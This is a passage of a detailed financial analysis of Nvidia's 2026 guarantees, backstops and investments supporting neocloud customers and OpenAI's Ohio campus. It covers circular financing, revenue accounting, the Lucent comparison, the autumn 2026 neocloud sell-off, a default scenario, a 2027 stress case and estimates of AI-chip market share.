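The neocloud in the earlier backstop example borrowed $800 million at 8% and repaid it at $200 million a year over five years. If Nvidia promised that the GPUs would be worth at least $200 million after those five years, the lender could let the neocloud repay that much of the loan by selling them at the end, which would cut the yearly payment to about $166 million. If the GPUs sold for only $120 million, Nvidia would pay the other $80 million.

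Such a promise of residual-value support would address lenders' worry that GPUs lose value quickly. Nvidia's own new products cause much of that loss, and under the promise Nvidia would share the cost when a new generation pushed down the price of an older one.

### The total in October

By October 25, Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio project still accounted for up to $105 billion, so the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

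In July, all of those other guarantees were for neoclouds. The new ones may be too, but they could also support another AI lab or developer. If they are for neoclouds, Nvidia's overall support for neoclouds grew, because its lease guarantees rose by more than twice as much as its AI cloud agreements fell over the same period. More of that support would also be going toward buildings.

In November, Kress said Nvidia would have to pay only if a partner defaulted on its obligations and the guarantee's other conditions were met. In Ohio, those conditions include that the data center is ready for service and that the landlord intends to end the lease.

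Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe. The Ohio guarantees could not have cost Nvidia anything yet, because the first data center won't be ready until 2028 at the earliest. The neocloud guarantees are older, but they have existed only during a shortage of computing power, when even a struggling neocloud could find customers and pay its rent.

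## How much of Nvidia's demand rests on its own support

Companies that buy Nvidia's chips can now pay for them partly with Nvidia's cash, or with loans that Nvidia's promises helped them get. Critics call this circular financing and worry that some of Nvidia's sales would disappear without the support.

The Federal Reserve used the term "circular financing" in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary, says the Fed found that GPU makers often guarantee a resale value for chips that smaller companies pledge as collateral. Chip designers and hyperscalers often also buy shares in those companies, and the Fed applied the term to this combination of guarantees and share purchases.

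*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, uses a broader definition that covers any investment between companies that also trade with each other. It covers mergers, share purchases and joint ventures from 2021 to 2025. Of the deals in which one AI firm invested in another, 16.1% were between firms that also had a supply relationship, but those deals made up 46.4% of the money. On average, they were about 4.5 times as large as the rest.

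A circular deal can have a good reason. Frost and colleagues point to the need to secure scarce inputs and to differences in what each side knows. Nvidia, for example, can probably judge better than a bank whether a new data center will work. So we can't tell whether a customer's demand is real just from Nvidia's support.

### Where a supported sale can come from

Nvidia's support can bring real demand forward. Suppose a neocloud has customers waiting for 5,000 GPUs, but its bank won't lend until the company has another year of results. With Nvidia's help, the company buys the chips now. Nvidia gains a sale this year and may lose one next year, and the customers get computing power sooner.

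Nvidia's support can also create sales that customer demand doesn't justify. A neocloud might build a site because Nvidia has covered much of the risk, and then find nobody to rent it. Nvidia records the same revenue when it ships the chips, whether or not the site finds customers. Weak demand would show up later as idle machines, falling rents and payments under Nvidia's backstops. In July 2026, Nvidia expected to pay almost nothing under its backstops before February 2027, so there was little sign of such sales then.

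Nvidia is renting its own chips back from IREN under a $3.4 billion cloud contract. The equipment for the contract includes perhaps $1.5 billion of Nvidia products. If Nvidia had put these products in its own data center, it would have spent about $0.4 billion making them and recorded no revenue. Because it sells them through Dell instead, it records about $1.5 billion of revenue around the time of delivery and $3.4 billion of rental costs over the following five years.

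The rent also pays for the building, electricity, staff and IREN's borrowing, so the difference isn't a gift. Nvidia needs the computing power, but the demand comes from its own research budget, and the arrangement raises its profit in the first year and lowers it in the following years.

### What the $170 billion contains

The Information's estimate that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion "on the line" combines several kinds of support. The table breaks it down using Nvidia's July-quarter figures, in billions of dollars.

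| Support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---:|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to 105 | If OpenAI defaults and other conditions are met |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | Up to 3.5 | If a neocloud defaults |
| AI cloud agreements | Up to 36 | If neoclouds can't sell the capacity to others |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | 20 | Unless another company takes them over |
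| Investments in AI cloud providers | More than 7 | Partly paid already |
| **Total** | **More than 171.5** | |

Guarantees tied to OpenAI, which is not a neocloud, account for about 61% of the total. Nvidia agreed to them in August, after the July quarter had ended. Without them, the total is about $66.5 billion, including $20 billion of leases that Nvidia could pass on to any kind of company. The remaining $46.5 billion or so, about 27% of the original total, clearly supports neoclouds.

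Nvidia had spent at most about $7 billion of the $171.5 billion, the portion made up of investments. The other amounts are maximums, and Nvidia is unlikely to owe all of them at once. For example, a neocloud can use the rent Nvidia pays under a backstop to pay its own landlord, which can keep Nvidia from having to pay under a lease guarantee too. Nvidia also gets computing power or buildings in return for some of its payments, while a guarantee payment mostly covers someone else's loss.

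Nvidia's $20 billion of leases last about 15 years. If Nvidia paid the rent in equal yearly amounts, the leases would cost about $14 billion in today's money, at a 5% discount rate.

The Fed had a similar problem when it added up commitments at seven large technology companies, including Nvidia. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts (under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered). The Fed cautioned that these undiscounted amounts were "not directly comparable" with debt.

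Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the $3 trillion from company filings and attributed only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion, to guarantees for other companies. Nvidia's $108.5 billion must be most of those guarantees. Companies other than Nvidia have mainly committed to leases and orders for themselves.

The guarantees also have value even though Nvidia hasn't paid anything under them. The Fed noted that such arrangements let strong companies support weaker ones "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong ones. A recession or a fall in AI spending could therefore hurt Nvidia more than would be expected from its reported debt.

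Nvidia's guarantees and AI cloud agreements totaled $150 billion by October 25, up from $144.5 billion in July. Excluding OpenAI, they rose from $39.5 billion to $45 billion. There is no comparable October figure for Nvidia's direct investments in neoclouds or the leases it expects to pass on.

In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at a much larger $540 billion. The headline figure was $390 billion, and the difference is exactly the $150 billion of guarantees and AI cloud agreements. The $390 billion is therefore probably what Nvidia has promised to pay its suppliers. Those promises are a bet on demand, but they don't help any customer pay for chips.

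### Estimating the supported sales

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to the companies it supports, but its other figures can be used to estimate an upper limit. In the October quarter, ACIE, the category that contains neoclouds, brought in $47.5 billion. Subtracting a little under $4 billion for carmakers, banks, manufacturers and health care companies leaves about $44 billion, or 38% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. Supported neoclouds could account for all $44 billion only if Nvidia supported every neocloud and no other AI company or government bought chips directly.

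A narrower estimate counts only the equipment that Nvidia's support could help finance. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power. That implies about $27 billion of equipment per gigawatt, close to Nvidia's own figure of $25 billion for Blackwell. The $27 billion figure is too low for Vera Rubin, for which Nvidia expects to sell $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt.

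The estimates below are in billions of dollars. Except for the share purchases, the low case assumes $25 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt and the high case assumes $40 billion.

| Nvidia's support | Equipment, low | Equipment, high |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share purchases in CoreWeave and Nebius | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| AI cloud agreements | 15.9 | 50.8 |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | 10.7 | 17.1 |
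| Computing rented for Nvidia's research | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| **Total** | **37.0** | **101.7** |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Lenders cover 70% to 80% of the spending that Nvidia's $4 billion of share purchases supports. Two-thirds of the total goes to computing equipment, all of it from Nvidia.
- The $36 billion of AI cloud agreements pays for five years of capacity, at the price in IREN's contract in the low case and half that price in the high case.
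- The $3.5 billion of lease guarantees covers six years of rent, and the yearly rent is 10% of what the building and its power supply cost.
- The research rentals include only IREN's contract in the low case. In the high case, all $29 billion goes to neoclouds for new equipment, at IREN's price.

If Nvidia delivers this equipment evenly over two years, it will sell $4.6 billion to $12.7 billion of it each quarter. That is 10% to 27% of ACIE revenue and 4% to 11% of total revenue in the October quarter. If the deliveries take one year, the percentages double, to as much as 54% of ACIE revenue and 22% of total revenue.

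The two-year figures deserve more weight because some of the sites are probably unfinished. The estimate counts a site twice if it has both a backstop and a lease guarantee. But it leaves out older investments, guarantees added since July and any deals that Nvidia's reputation alone helped a neocloud close.

These sales are linked to Nvidia's support, but some would have happened without it. While chips are scarce and Nvidia has other buyers, the number that depended on that support could be close to zero.

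None of these estimates includes the Ohio campus, which had probably produced no chip sales by October. If Nvidia delivered the roughly $170 billion of equipment for the guaranteed part over four and a half years, those deliveries would add about $9 billion a quarter to its sales, or 8% of October-quarter revenue. Supported sales could therefore become a much larger part of Nvidia's business from late 2027.

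Nvidia does not disclose the figures needed to determine how much of its demand rests on its own support. The most useful would be its revenue from neoclouds, the share of that revenue from companies with a backstop or guarantee, and the equipment each agreement covers. Investors would also need to know the rents Nvidia has promised and how much of the capacity other customers have already taken.

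### When a supported sale counts as revenue

Under American accounting rules, Nvidia can generally record a sale once the customer controls the equipment, as long as Nvidia will probably collect the money. The customer doesn't need to have installed the chips or found anyone to rent them. If Nvidia's backing helps a neocloud get a loan, the loan makes it more likely that Nvidia will collect.

The rules are stricter about payments a supplier makes to its customer. The supplier has to subtract them from its revenue unless it gets a separate product or service in return. If it pays more than that product or service is worth, it subtracts the excess.

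Suppose Nvidia sells a neocloud $1 billion of equipment and pays it $300 million for computing power with a market price of $250 million. Nvidia would subtract the $50 million overpayment from its revenue, recording $950 million of revenue and a $250 million cost. If it got nothing for the $300 million, it would record $700 million of revenue. Similarly, buying a customer's shares at a fair price leaves revenue unchanged.

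The rule also covers payments to companies that buy through a reseller, so it applies to IREN, which bought through Dell. But Nvidia seems to be paying IREN roughly the market price for computing power. Nvidia can therefore probably record the full sale, and its revenue figure won't show that the final buyer was also its supplier.

If a seller promises to take back the equipment itself, or keeps control of particular machines for most of their useful lives, accountants may treat the deal as a lease or a loan instead of an ordinary sale. Nvidia describes its agreements with neoclouds as commitments to rent computing capacity, which are easier to treat separately from the sale.

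Nvidia also supports customers by letting them pay later. It reported that customers owed it $63.1 billion in July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January. Tunguz (2026) calculated in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that the average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter, after staying between 43 and 46 days for two years. At July's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion in credit.

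Tunguz connects this with customers that have weaker finances, and contrasts 64% growth over six months in the money owed to Nvidia with 18% growth in revenue over three months. The different periods exaggerate the contrast. Kress attributed the change to large agreements with "certain investment-grade customers", which excludes most neoclouds. Some of those customers could be server makers such as Dell that sell to neoclouds, but Nvidia didn't name them.

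### The critics and Nvidia's replies

Officials have mostly criticized the lack of information. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", as Lichtenberg reports. Both concerns apply even if the demand is real, because investors who can't tell how much of it is real may sell everything when one neocloud gets into trouble.

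Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the stronger claim in November 2025 that suppliers were funding almost all the customers in the AI boom and that true demand from end users was very small.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts", Dina reports. He had argued that demand was also becoming more varied. A year earlier, he said, "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but by August 2026 there were several leading labs and many start-ups. Kress likewise credited ACIE's growth to "end-demand from AI natives, enterprises, and sovereign customers".

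Burry's claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Hyperscalers, which mostly pay with their own cash and borrowing, bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the October quarter. Kress also said customers were using all the computing power in every cloud Nvidia serves, which is good evidence against widespread idle capacity, at least as of August.

Full data centers don't show that their users can keep paying. Many AI labs and start-ups pay for computing with investors' money, and Nvidia is one of those investors. It spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in the first nine months of its fiscal year. Even if all of that money had come back as chip orders, it would be about 20% of Nvidia's revenue over the same period, so these investments alone can't explain most of its sales. Loans raised on top of the investments could make the effect larger.

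Huang's argument about variety also applies less well to guarantees than to sales, because OpenAI accounted for up to $105 billion (89%) of the $118 billion that Nvidia had guaranteed by October.

### The comparison with Lucent

Lucent, which made telephone equipment, is the best-known example of a supplier that financed its customers during a boom. By September 2000 it had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Many of those customers were young phone companies that were losing money. When investors stopped funding them, Lucent lost both loans and future orders, and its yearly revenue fell by more than half within two years.

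Nvidia told analysts in a November 2025 memo that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on financing customers to increase its revenue. That claim was easier to defend before Nvidia made most of its 2026 commitments. Its $150 billion of guarantees and AI cloud agreements in October equaled about 32% of that quarter's annualized revenue, or about 10% without OpenAI.

These percentages make the two companies look more alike than they are. Lucent lent customers money and equipment and depended on them for repayment. Most of Nvidia's commitments cost it nothing unless a customer defaults or can't sell its computing power. But Nvidia would probably have to pay when its chip sales were also falling, and Lucent's losses came at a similarly bad time.

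Lucent's relationship with Winstar, a wireless and internet company, shows how financing can distort sales. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network, and Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it so that Lucent could report more revenue. In a separate case, the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2004 that Lucent had improperly recorded about $1.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000. Any supplier with power over a customer's financing could push that customer to buy early, but the size of Nvidia's commitments isn't evidence that Nvidia has done so.

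Nvidia is in a much stronger financial position than Lucent was. Lucent's operations were producing little cash by 2000, while Nvidia's produced $74.4 billion in the six months to July 2026. Nvidia still spent more than that. It used 57% of the cash to buy other companies' shares and spent another $45.3 billion on share buybacks and dividends. It also borrowed $24.9 billion. It could stop the buybacks if it needed money for guarantees.

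Nvidia's hyperscaler customers are also richer than most of Lucent's start-up customers were, though their advantage is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by five of them will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. According to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study found that data center builders were borrowing more while chipmakers still paid for their own expansion.

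GPUs are better collateral than fiber in one way and worse in another. Phone companies laid far more fiber than they could use, and much of it sat idle after the crash, whereas neoclouds were renting out their GPUs in 2026 and could move them from one customer to another. But fiber stays useful for decades, so someone who bought a bankrupt phone company's cables in 2002 could wait years for traffic to grow. The owner of a 2026 GPU has to find customers before newer chips make it obsolete.

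## What happened when investors pulled back in autumn 2026

In June 2026, companies could still borrow fairly cheaply to finance a data center with CoreWeave as its tenant. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that Applied Digital, which builds and leases out data centers, had sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) at 7% to finance one. By mid-October, investors wanted a yield of about 15% to hold CoreWeave's own bonds.

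### The October sell-off

CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply on October 14, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The shares lost more than 25% over the five trading days to October 16. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) put the peak yield on a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 above 16%. Investors were much warier of CoreWeave than of risky borrowers in general, although the average junk bond yield also reached an 18-month high of 8.41% that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

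A bond pays fixed interest, so its yield rises when its price falls. In early November, one CoreWeave bond due in 2032 paid 9.625% interest but yielded more than 16% (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*). That implies a price of roughly 77 cents for each dollar CoreWeave has to repay. The higher yield doesn't raise CoreWeave's payments on that bond, but a new lender would probably want a similar return. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's.

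The fall soon spread to Nebius and CoreWeave. Their shares each lost more than 5% on October 20 after Elice, a South Korean neocloud, listed its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Three AI Computing Stocks Fall in Early U.S. Trading, Led by Nebius* (2026). In *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, Thoelcke (2026) calculated that both companies had lost roughly half their value in the month to November 6.

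The table compares the prices Nvidia agreed to earlier in the year with midday share prices on November 24, as reported in *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026).

| Company | Nvidia's price | November 24 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoreWeave | $87.20 | $41.69 | −52% |
| Nebius | About $95 | $85.50 | −10% |
| IREN | $70 (right to buy) | $12.46 | −82% |

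Nvidia had paper losses of about $1.0 billion on the CoreWeave shares it bought in January and $0.2 billion on its Nebius warrant. It lost no cash on IREN, because it had never used its right to buy shares. Assuming 80% volatility, as before, the Black-Scholes formula values that right at about $0.1 billion, down from $1.0 billion in May. IREN's shareholders had lost 77% of the value of their shares since May 11.

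The pullback had more than one cause. Owen, citing CNBC, pointed to new political obstacles for data centers, while Moadel mentioned worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran. Neocloud shares were still swinging widely in December. In early trading on December 4, Nebius and CoreWeave fell more than 10% and IREN more than 7%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股新云服务商走低，NEBIUS、CoreWeave跌超10%* (2026), which gave no reason.

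### Firmus and the delayed listings

On October 9, the Australian neocloud Firmus canceled its stock market listing. It had hoped to raise $5 billion, which would have been the second-largest sale of new shares in Australia's history. Murdoch and Chen (2026), in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*, reported lukewarm demand. Firmus blamed market conditions and said it would raise money privately instead.

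The price was probably a large part of the problem. Firmus wanted a valuation of $30.6 billion, nearly three times its previous one (Levi, 2026, *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO*). A German report, *Nvidia-Partner zieht Börsengang zurück* (2026), gave Firmus's revenue as 51 million. If that is in US dollars, the valuation was about 600 times revenue. Dina reported that John Pearce, who runs investments at a large Australian pension fund, liked the company's story but said "it just doesn't have a compelling valuation".

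The failed listing is weak evidence that Firmus lacked customers. It more strongly suggests that Nvidia's support doesn't persuade outside shareholders to pay whatever price is asked, since Nvidia had invested in Firmus's last three funding rounds and promised the backstop.

By late October, Firmus was trying to raise at least $2 billion privately, according to Parekh. Nvidia was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*. An investment of $300 million, for example, would make up 15% of a $2 billion round. The talks could still have failed.

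Other companies that Nvidia supports also put off selling shares. Parekh reports that Lambda pulled or postponed its listing plans. Nscale and SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus, published their listing documents in September but had not gone further by late October. CoreWeave's chief executive privately blamed younger neoclouds such as Firmus for damaging the sector's reputation. That may be partly fair, but investors also had a reason to worry about CoreWeave itself, which had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

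### Huang's resignation and return

On November 12, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after disclosures about his personal behavior. Colette Kress took over as interim chief executive. On the company's earnings call five days later, board chair Harvey Jones said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). The board reinstated Huang on November 23.

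On the call, Kress promised to examine future investments, commitments and guarantees rigorously. The next day, CoreWeave's shares fell more than 6%, IREN's more than 4% and Nebius's about 1%. AktienCheck's *Nvidia dreht den Geldhahn zu* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to her remarks and partly to new American export rules for AI chips. It also cited Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport, who expected Nvidia to scale back its $500 billion financing plan under Kress. The plan was not binding when Nvidia announced it, so the company could scale it back without breaking a contract.

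Neocloud shares rallied when Huang returned, and CoreWeave's bonds rose too. Bondholders care mainly about being repaid, so this suggests that some investors thought his return made CoreWeave safer. But much of the rally was gone by midday on November 24, when IREN was down 15%, CoreWeave 14% and Nebius 13%. Nvidia fell 8%, so investors were not reacting only to news about neoclouds.

Kress was interim chief for 11 days, and there is no public sign that Nvidia signed or dropped any neocloud deal because of the change. Nvidia had begun to shorten its credit support in October, while Huang was still in charge. Its commitments under AI cloud agreements fell that quarter, but its guarantees rose by more.

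Her request that neoclouds bring their own capital and powered buildings would still have changed which companies qualified if Nvidia had applied it for longer. CoreWeave could probably have met it, while a company like Firmus would have struggled. It is unclear whether Huang kept the stricter standard after he returned. His willingness to negotiate with Firmus in October suggests he was more open than she was to helping a company that outside investors had turned down.

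### Short of customers or short of money

Huang said in October that demand was "off the charts". If he was right, neoclouds were short of money rather than customers. IREN's figures partly support that view.

At the end of September, IREN had about $20 billion of signed contracts, or 22 times its annualized revenue. It planned to spend about $5 billion a quarter, but its revenue in the September quarter was $228 million. Even with very high profit margins, IREN couldn't pay for that out of current income, so it depends on outside money no matter how much customers want its GPUs.

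IREN still needed to raise $6 billion. At the November 24 share price, the company was worth only about $5 billion, based on its average share count in the September quarter. To raise the $6 billion by selling shares at that price, it would have had to issue about 480 million, more than doubling the number in existence. IREN was more likely to use customer prepayments and loans against GPUs, as it did for its Mackenzie expansion.

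However, the value of a signed contract depends on whether IREN can deliver and the customer can pay. IREN's Daniel Roberts told investors on November 5 that their main question had shifted from the size of contracts to whether a contract could be "delivered, financed and run at a profit". IREN's net loss for the quarter didn't show whether it could do this, because the company was paying for sites that had not yet started earning.

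Higher interest rates also make it harder to run a profitable site. At 15% interest instead of 8%, the neocloud in the earlier backstop example would pay its lender about $239 million a year instead of $200 million. Without Nvidia's promise, it would have to sell 75% of its capacity, rather than 65%, to break even. If it sold 70%, it would lose $19 million a year instead of making $20 million.

CoreWeave has the same problem on a larger scale. If it had to replace all $35.6 billion of its June debt, each extra percentage point of interest would cost about $356 million a year, although fixed-rate bonds delay much of the effect until they come due. CoreWeave may also have cheaper options than issuing more junk bonds. On October 22, Burns (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that analysts still saw other ways for heavily indebted neoclouds to raise money.

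Huang's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for 2026. Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in the October quarter while neoclouds' shares were falling, and on November 17 the company forecast another rise, to $130 billion. But a lender making a five-year loan needs the borrower to still have customers in 2031. Capital may have become scarce partly because investors doubted that demand would last, and strong sales in 2026 can't show whether it will.

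### How a neocloud's default would spread

If a neocloud ran out of money, its shareholders would normally lose first. Its lenders would have a claim on the GPUs and its landlord a claim for rent. Nvidia might lose money in several ways at once. The order and size of the losses would vary with the contracts, most of which are private.

The backstop example can illustrate one possible sequence. Shareholders put in $200 million of the $1 billion that the equipment cost. Suppose the neocloud chose Nvidia's shorter support, which has now ended, and still owes the lender $360 million. Suppose also that:

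- Nvidia owns 10% of the shares.
- The building costs $20 million a year, and Nvidia has guaranteed the rent for another three years.
- The neocloud has placed $24 million in escrow for the landlord.

A general slump then cuts GPU rents by 40%, and the neocloud can sell only 60% of its capacity. Its revenue falls from $400 million a year to $144 million. It needs $60 million for running costs and $200 million for the lender, so it is $116 million short.

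The neocloud would first try to sell new shares or persuade the lender to wait. If neither worked, it would default on the loan and probably enter bankruptcy. A court might stop creditors from seizing anything at first. The lender would want to keep the site running, because GPUs earn nothing without power and lose value in a warehouse. It might pay the landlord for a while so that another operator could take over.

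Suppose no operator wants the site and the GPUs sell for 25% of their original price. The losses, in millions of dollars, would be:

| | Invested or owed | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shareholders other than Nvidia | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| GPU lender | 360 | 250 | 110 |
| Landlord, for guaranteed rent | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nvidia, on its shares | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nvidia, on its guarantee | 36 | 0 | 36 |

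The landlord gets $24 million from escrow and $36 million from Nvidia, if it meets the guarantee's conditions. It could still lose money later if it finds no new tenant before the guarantee ends. Nvidia loses $56 million in total, much less than the roughly $750 million gross profit it made on the equipment.

With a five-year backstop, the neocloud would probably survive. GPU rents would have fallen below Nvidia's promised price, so the neocloud would rent the whole site to Nvidia for $270 million a year and keep paying its lender. Nvidia would owe $540 million over the last two years. Even if Nvidia could rent the GPUs out again at the market rate of $144 million a year, it would lose about $250 million. Preventing the default could therefore cost Nvidia several times as much as letting it happen. The shorter support Nvidia began offering in October would move much of that loss back to lenders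 and shareholders.

### When redeploying chips stops working

Kress argues that Nvidia can limit its losses by moving chips to other customers. This works well if one badly run neocloud fails during a shortage. Another company takes over the GPUs at close to the old rent, the lender recovers its money, and Nvidia may pay little. If Firmus had failed in October 2026 because it couldn't raise money, other companies would probably have used its machines, as long as they were already installed in a powered building.

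Nvidia's backing would fail if too few customers wanted computing power from any neocloud. Rents would fall, and more neoclouds would require Nvidia to pay for their unsold capacity. Lenders would recover less from used GPUs and so become unwilling to finance new ones. Nvidia's stakes would lose value, and its new chips would have to compete with cheap used ones. These problems would make one another worse.

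Such a fall could start with a few AI labs. According to Fortune (2026), Kress expected demand from the labs to make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. Some labs buy computing power from both neoclouds and hyperscalers, so if they cut back, both kinds of cloud would have spare capacity at the same time.

The autumn sell-off only partly tested Kress's argument, which would be weakest if chip rents and resale prices collapsed. Nvidia's stakes lost value and borrowing became more expensive, but neither rents nor resale prices had yet collapsed, and Nvidia's sales kept growing.

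Her other point, that Nvidia's commitments would not all fall due together, is sounder for the backstops, because their payments are spread over many years. The Ohio guarantees, however, all depend on one customer, OpenAI. If it became insolvent, it would probably default on several phases of the campus at once. Nvidia could postpone its decision on each phase for up to a year, but that would help little if the slump lasted longer.

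Nvidia has also promised its suppliers far more than it has promised neoclouds. In *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元*, 卜 relays an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis of $530 billion in commitments that do not appear as debt on Nvidia's balance sheet, more than half of them for supplies. SemiAnalysis thought Nvidia's growing profits could support over $1 trillion of such commitments but questioned whether Nvidia could meet all of them in a downturn.

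### Stress case: a slump in 2027

The following case is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from Nvidia's profit in the October quarter and assumes a severe slump throughout its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027:

- ACIE sales fall by half and hyperscaler sales by a quarter.
- Nvidia can't cancel or delay any supplies. It has ordered enough for the 75% revenue growth that Kress forecast in November, as Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported, and it writes off everything it doesn't use.
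- Neoclouds sell none of the capacity that Nvidia has backstopped for that year.
- Nvidia pays every guarantee outside Ohio in full, with no help from escrow or new tenants.
- Customers fail to pay a tenth of what they owed Nvidia in July.
- Its investments in other companies lose half their value.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Operating profit at the October-quarter rate | 310 |
| Lost sales, with no savings on supplies | −155 |
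| Supplies for growth that doesn't happen | −70 |
| Rent under backstops | −6 |
| Guarantees outside Ohio | −13 |
| Unpaid customer bills | −6 |
| Fall in the value of investments | −55 |
| **Profit left before tax** | **5** |

Nvidia would lose nearly all of a year's profit, but its backstops and guarantees would account for only $19 billion of the $305 billion in losses. The fall in the value of its investments would not use any cash, so on this simple measure it would have about $60 billion left before tax.

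Nvidia's cash position could be worse. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it turned about 63% of its operating profit into cash, partly because of taxes and slower payments from customers. At that rate, the $310 billion would yield about $197 billion in cash, $53 billion less than the $250 billion of cash losses. That estimate is probably too low, since in a slump Nvidia would pay less tax and collect old bills while issuing fewer new ones.

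Nvidia would very likely survive such a year, but it would have to stop most share buybacks and might need to borrow or sell investments. It would have little reason to offer neoclouds new support, although many would need it to refinance their loans.

The case excludes the Ohio guarantees, which won't have taken effect by then. If the slump came around 2032, when the guarantees would be near their peak under the illustrative schedule, an OpenAI default could add as much as $95 billion to Nvidia's losses before any recoveries. Nvidia's biggest single risk from supporting its customers would then be OpenAI rather than the neoclouds.

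## Effects on competition between AI chip makers

An AI cloud company that accepts Nvidia's money or credit usually spends much of it on Nvidia's chips, which leaves other chip makers with fewer customers to compete for. How much this hurts them depends on how many buyers remain open to other chips and on whether Nvidia's rivals can offer similar support.

### Nvidia's share of the market

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from about half to about 90%, mostly because they measure different things. Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the computing power that five chip makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same peak speed as each maker's chips.

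| Chip maker | Thousands of H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9% |

A Chinese news report, 夏 (2026), *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, put Nvidia's market share at about 90% in August 2026 but did not specify what it counted. Older estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, from the research group Epoch AI, help explain the gap. The table shows Nvidia's share in the third quarter of 2024, calculated from those estimates.

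| What the share counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---:|
| Number of chips | 47% |
| Computing power | 61% |
| Money spent on chips | 80% |
| Money spent, without Google's and Amazon's chips | 88% |

Nvidia's chips are faster than most others and cost much more, so its share of spending is higher than its share of chips. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centers, and many market estimates exclude such chips. The 90% figure therefore probably counts revenue from chips that companies sell to others.

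All these shares are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases computing power on technical specifications rather than performance in use, and for most individual chips, the high end of its range is about twice the low end. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. Halving Amazon's figure for late 2025 would raise Nvidia's share only to about 67%.

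Google's output has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* puts shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, that quarter's total would have been about 9 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share would still be about 22%.

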